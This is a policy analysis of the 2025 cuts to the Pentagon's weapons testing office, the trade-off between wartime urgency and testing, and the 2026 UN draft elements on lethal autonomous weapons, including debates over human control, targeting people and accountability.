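In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983. In a letter, members of Congress trace its origin to scandals over inadequate testing, including that of the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The office is independent of the programmes whose weapons it assesses, which matters because the people who run those programmes want them to succeed.

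On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 126 civilian posts before the order, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth argued in his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that some of the office's functions were redundant and were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

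The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of civilian posts had partly recovered, to 45, by January 2026. The land warfare team recovered least. It had 19 posts before the cuts, four just after them and five in January. The number of programmes on the testing office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

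Some of those removals would have happened anyway, because testing had finished or the programme had been cancelled or merged with another. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, including some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They warned that troops might receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

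The office has continued to report problems. In March 2026 it said that tests of Dark Eagle, the Army's new hypersonic missile, had not produced enough data to judge whether it was effective in combat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026).

Newer kinds of weapon may receive less attention. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks were on the oversight list, and the office's staff feared that the armed services might use this track to avoid some tests. The office must oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds, but it might not oversee a cheap drone unless an official adds the drone to the list. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests of an autonomous drone, but the service that wants the drone might be the only one judging the tests.

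By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing a Bloomberg story, says the office feared that other countries would use AI to find weaknesses in American weapons. That is a real concern, but removing the reports does little to address it, since they had been public for years and foreign governments have had ample time to copy them. POGO, an American watchdog group, found on 17 August that the files were still on the site without links, and published copies.

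### How much testing a war allows

Armies at war have a serious argument for testing less. A weapon held back for five months to complete 3,000 trials can't protect anyone during that time, and conditions at the front may have changed by the time it is ready. Ukrainian units also learn quickly from combat, where they face real jamming and weather. Some tests that peacetime officials demand may repeat earlier ones.

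Combat is a poor test of whether a weapon spares civilians. Operators soon notice if a drone fails to hit tanks, but a drone with no communications link can kill a farmer without anyone on its own side finding out. The same program may also run on thousands of drones, so any fault in it would affect them all.

If an army plans 10,000 attacks with software that picks the wrong target 1 per cent of the time, it can expect about 100 attacks on wrong targets. A test of 30 trials has only a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one such error, while a test of 300 trials has a 95 per cent chance. At 20 trials a day, the larger test takes about two weeks longer.

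If the new drones would save ten soldiers a day, a two-week delay would lead to about 135 more deaths. The army could prevent most of these deaths by sending the drones out at once with automatic target selection switched off, so that pilots select each target while the tests continue. It could also allow the drones to choose targets earlier in places where it has good reason to believe there are no civilians. Urgency is a better justification for limited testing of automatic steering than of software that decides what to attack in a town.

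Article 36 applies even in wartime or another emergency. It doesn't specify how many trials a weapon needs, but a state can't determine whether a weapon is lawful without knowing what it attacks. The Pentagon's 2025 cuts are even harder to justify as urgent, because Hegseth's order was a lasting reorganisation. By May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress the legally required analysis of the cuts' effects.

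Testing also helps only if someone acts on the results, and the Army failed to act on the Patriot's test results before 2003. An independent test office can't force a commander to act on its findings, but it can report them to Congress before the weapon is in use.

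## The draft United Nations rules on autonomous weapons

States review their own weapons, mostly in secret and by their own standards. Since 2013, governments have also been discussing common rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on draft elements for such rules. The elements are not binding. In November, the states gave themselves two more years to write a text but did not decide whether it would be a treaty.

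### A forum that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China and India. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. This gives the big military powers a reason to take part, since nobody can outvote them, but it slows decisions. In 2025 the members' annual meeting, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

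According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene informal meetings of experts. They set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and by 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles. In 2023 the members gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). They deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration.

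Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, circulated a draft and revised it during the talks. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March that in den Bosch considered progress urgent. The group met for 30 days over three years but still needed extra time on the last evening. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, though the report is dated 4 September.

### The definition in paragraph 25

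Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be able to find a target, choose it and attack it with deadly effect, all without its operator stepping in. The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

In den Bosch read out his understanding of these words a few hours before the group adopted them, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose or function. For example, the Patriot can fire by itself in automatic mode, so it would seem to meet the definition even when its crew has chosen the mode that requires their consent.

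The capability test also applies to loss of life. The draft rules cover a drone that can kill, even if its crew sends it against an unattended radar, but not a jammer that can only disable electronics.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to mark the border with semi-autonomous weapons. It means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. As under the American definition, a system that selects its own targets from within a class is autonomous. The same difficulty remains when drones arrive after the formation they were sent to attack has scattered.

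### A weapon made of three machines

The word "combination" extends the definition to systems that divide the work among several machines. For example, a surveillance drone might spot a lorry, a program on a distant computer might select it as a target, and a second drone might attack it. If the definition covered only single machines, an army could avoid it by dividing the work in this way.

Sari thinks the looser final wording, "operating together", may go too far in the other direction. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under those drafts. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant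 the same thing and only avoided terms that delegates understood in different ways, but Sari doubts this.

In a large network, the machines that find, select and attack can also change from minute to minute. If 20 drones can search, three programs can select and 40 drones can attack, there are 20 × 3 × 40 = 2,400 possible combinations. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination will be the weapon system. The definition rests on capability, so a sensor might count as a component simply because it could send a target to a weapon, and might then need a legal review under Article 36. He says it is unclear whether the experts intended this.

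A state could address this problem by reviewing the network as a whole, with a list of the sensors and weapons allowed to join it. Testers could then focus on the worst combinations, such as the poorest camera with the largest warhead.

If a person has to approve each lorry before the second drone attacks, that person is intervening, so the network isn't acting autonomously. But if an officer can turn off the approval step in a settings menu, the network is still *capable* of attacking without approval. Read literally, paragraph 25 would cover the network whether the setting is on or off. Governments that describe their targeting software as mere decision support will probably dispute that reading.

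### Prohibitions and human control

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), sets out the other elements in full, so readers can see what changed later. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature or could not be used lawfully by anyone. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians. Both prohibitions restate existing law.

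Another prohibition, more useful in practice, forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. The same drone might meet this requirement over open sea but not over a town. Using a drone programmed to attack anything it finds in an area would be very hard to justify unless the people launching it knew who was there.

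For the human role, the draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In den Bosch had asked delegations in 2025 whether people always had to supervise the moment of selection and attack, or could sometimes exercise control beforehand, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes. The phrase allows both. The draft gives it some content through practical measures:

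- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses what the law requires;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

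A commander following these measures might send a drone to attack one tank within an area of ten square kilometres and set the drone to shut down after 20 minutes. But the draft, like the American directive, sets no maximum area or time.

States should also carry out legal reviews, test weapons in realistic conditions, and train operators and commanders to understand what the weapons can and cannot do. They should provide understandable interfaces and take steps against automation bias. Most of these duties are worded with "should", which is weaker than the "must" in the paragraphs on individual accountability and incident investigation.

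By September 2026 delegates were using the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that any "must" in the report binds states only to the extent of their existing obligations. Other governments interpret the wording as requiring more, but they will find it hard to claim that everyone agreed to something stricter, because Türkiye made its understanding a condition of joining the consensus.

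### What the last months removed

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), transcripts of the meetings and later government statements show the main changes after December.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a weapon system | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
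| Law that human control must serve | All international law, especially the law of war | Law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Deleted |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | No such limit |
| Weapon changing its own mission | Not significantly, unless a person intervenes | Missing, according to France |
| Review of modified weapons | Required for changes that significantly affect targeting or effects | Missing, according to France |
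| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | Added by July, then deleted |

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair gave a more technical reason for deleting the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The deletion also changed the numbering, so some paragraph numbers in comments on the July draft don't match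 the final report.

The most damaging loss is probably the clause on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These terms mean that people can predict what a weapon will attack, count on it to behave consistently, find out why it selected a target, and later reconstruct what happened. The clause was still in the draft on 3 September, although the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms.

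Presenting the report four days after its adoption, in den Bosch said it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement covers some of what predictability means, as does the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate. Neither rule would require an army to record why a drone attacked one vehicle and not another. Without such a record, investigators may be unable to tell a software fault from a bad order.

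Human Rights Watch still considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a minimum and warned against any further deletions. Neither Human Rights Watch nor France lists training among the losses.

### Whether machines may target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted two additions that the report does not contain. It set them out in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August in response to the July draft.

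The first addition would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ban would cover weapons used in this way as well as those designed for it, so an army could not evade the ban by setting an anti-vehicle drone to target infantry.

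The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk serious violations. They could hit civilians and kill soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An attack that leaves no chance of surrender may amount to denying quarter, which is a war crime. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires when it detects a person could hardly meet that standard.

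The second addition would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could not attack a civilian bus, for example, even while it was carrying soldiers. Earlier drafts contained a similar limit, but the chair dropped it before July.

The proposed ban on targeting people would not have protected the three people killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone was apparently looking for propane tanks. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, the other proposal, would have ruled out that attack. It would not have saved the airmen whom Patriot missiles killed in 2003, since the computer had reported incoming missiles and their aircraft were military too.

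Opponents argue that existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting on 8 September, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States wanted to work out in more detail how existing rules apply. India warned against stigmatising new technology.

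These governments are right that killing a surrendering soldier is already illegal with any weapon. They can also point out that the ICRC's proposal would, oddly, let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with four people inside but not attack a single soldier beside it. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also make autonomous weapons less useful militarily, because armies carry much of their ammunition in ordinary lorries, which an autonomous drone could not lawfully hunt for.

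The distinction between tanks and soldiers makes more sense as a rule about what machines can recognise, because sensors are poor at recognising surrender. Existing law already forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, but someone has to prove each case, often after the only witnesses are dead. A ban on targeting people would let a legal reviewer reject the weapon before anyone used it, which seems a good reason to accept the ban. The case for the second limit is less clear, because it would also stop some attacks on lorries that commanders have good grounds to think are carrying shells along an empty road.

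On 3 December 2026, twelve days after the review conference closed, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### Who answers when the machine is wrong

The experts started from the principle that the law of war places duties on states and people, not on machines. Under the December draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons because they cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. This rules out blaming the machine, but determining which person or state is responsible takes more work.

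A state is easier to hold responsible than an individual, because nobody has to prove that a particular officer meant to harm civilians. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. But there must still have been a violation. The state has probably broken its duty to take precautions if planners launched a drone without checking whether families lived nearby. If they did everything feasible and the software failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the state may have broken no rule.

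Criminal law has a stricter test, because a war crime generally requires intent. A commander who deliberately aims a drone at a village is as guilty as if he had used a rifle. His guilt is less clear if he knows that a drone often mistakes farmers for soldiers and launches it anyway. Some war crimes tribunals have accepted recklessness as sufficient, but the Statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires the accused to know that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who reasonably trusts a well-tested weapon commits no crime if it fails.

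Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. That rule doesn't fit a machine well, since a drone that shoots the wrong person has not committed a crime that its commander could have punished.

A commander's knowledge is harder to judge when he uses many weapons. Suppose a general approves 2,000 attacks by drones that choose the wrong target once in 1,000 times. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, so he can be fairly sure that somebody will die by mistake. Yet the officer who launches any one drone can be 99.9 per cent sure that it will not choose the wrong target. Neither intends to kill a civilian. An artillery commander is in a similar position, except that he decides where each shell should land.

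Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap. It partly predates autonomous weapons, because honest human mistakes also go unpunished, as the Kabul strike did. Autonomous weapons probably widen it. After Kabul, investigators could ask the strike cell why it had believed that Ahmadi was a bomber. When software picks the target, there may be no one who held any belief about the person killed, and the choices that led to the death may be spread among a programmer, a tester and a commander who never met.

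Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that new rules must cover more than individual human intent, because weapons that learn respond to countless features of their surroundings and the law was written for human decisions. One way would be to punish people for what they did before the attack, such as failing to test the weapon or limit its area of operation. Prosecutors would then not need to show that anyone foresaw a particular death. Campaigners want to solve the problem through the weapon's design. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be held meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control.

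Both approaches need evidence. The December draft would have required states to maintain effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. The adopted report omits both that requirement and the clause on traceability. It affirms that people are responsible, but without these provisions it does little to help anyone establish who they are. France said after the adoption that the practical implementation of accountability was among the subjects still missing.

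### The decision of 21 November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus what to do next. The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the draft had grown from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later, including 70 members of the convention. Those 70 are 55 per cent of the members, enough to win a simple vote but not enough under the consensus rule, which gives every member a veto.

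Positions at the preparatory meeting in September ranged widely. Austria said that only negotiations, not more discussion, would settle anything. South Africa agreed that members should get a clear mandate to negotiate. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it merely repeated its old mandate. France preferred negotiations but was willing to accept less. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States asked for several more years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions.

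In November the American government proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia continued to resist binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). On 21 November the members agreed that the experts would draw up rules over two years, 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

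Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, treats the outcome as a failure because 13 years of talks have produced no binding rules. That is accurate, though the new task goes further than the last one, which was to formulate elements. The two-year period is also much closer to what the treaty's supporters wanted than the American proposal was. But the same consensus rule will apply at the end, so a government that does not want a treaty can help write the text, weaken it during the talks, and still refuse in 2028 to make it binding.

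States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after CCW talks had fallen short. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. Outside the CCW, no single government could block a ban on weapons that target people, but the ban would not bind a government that refused to join. The United States and Russia have not joined the treaty on anti-personnel mines or the one on cluster munitions.
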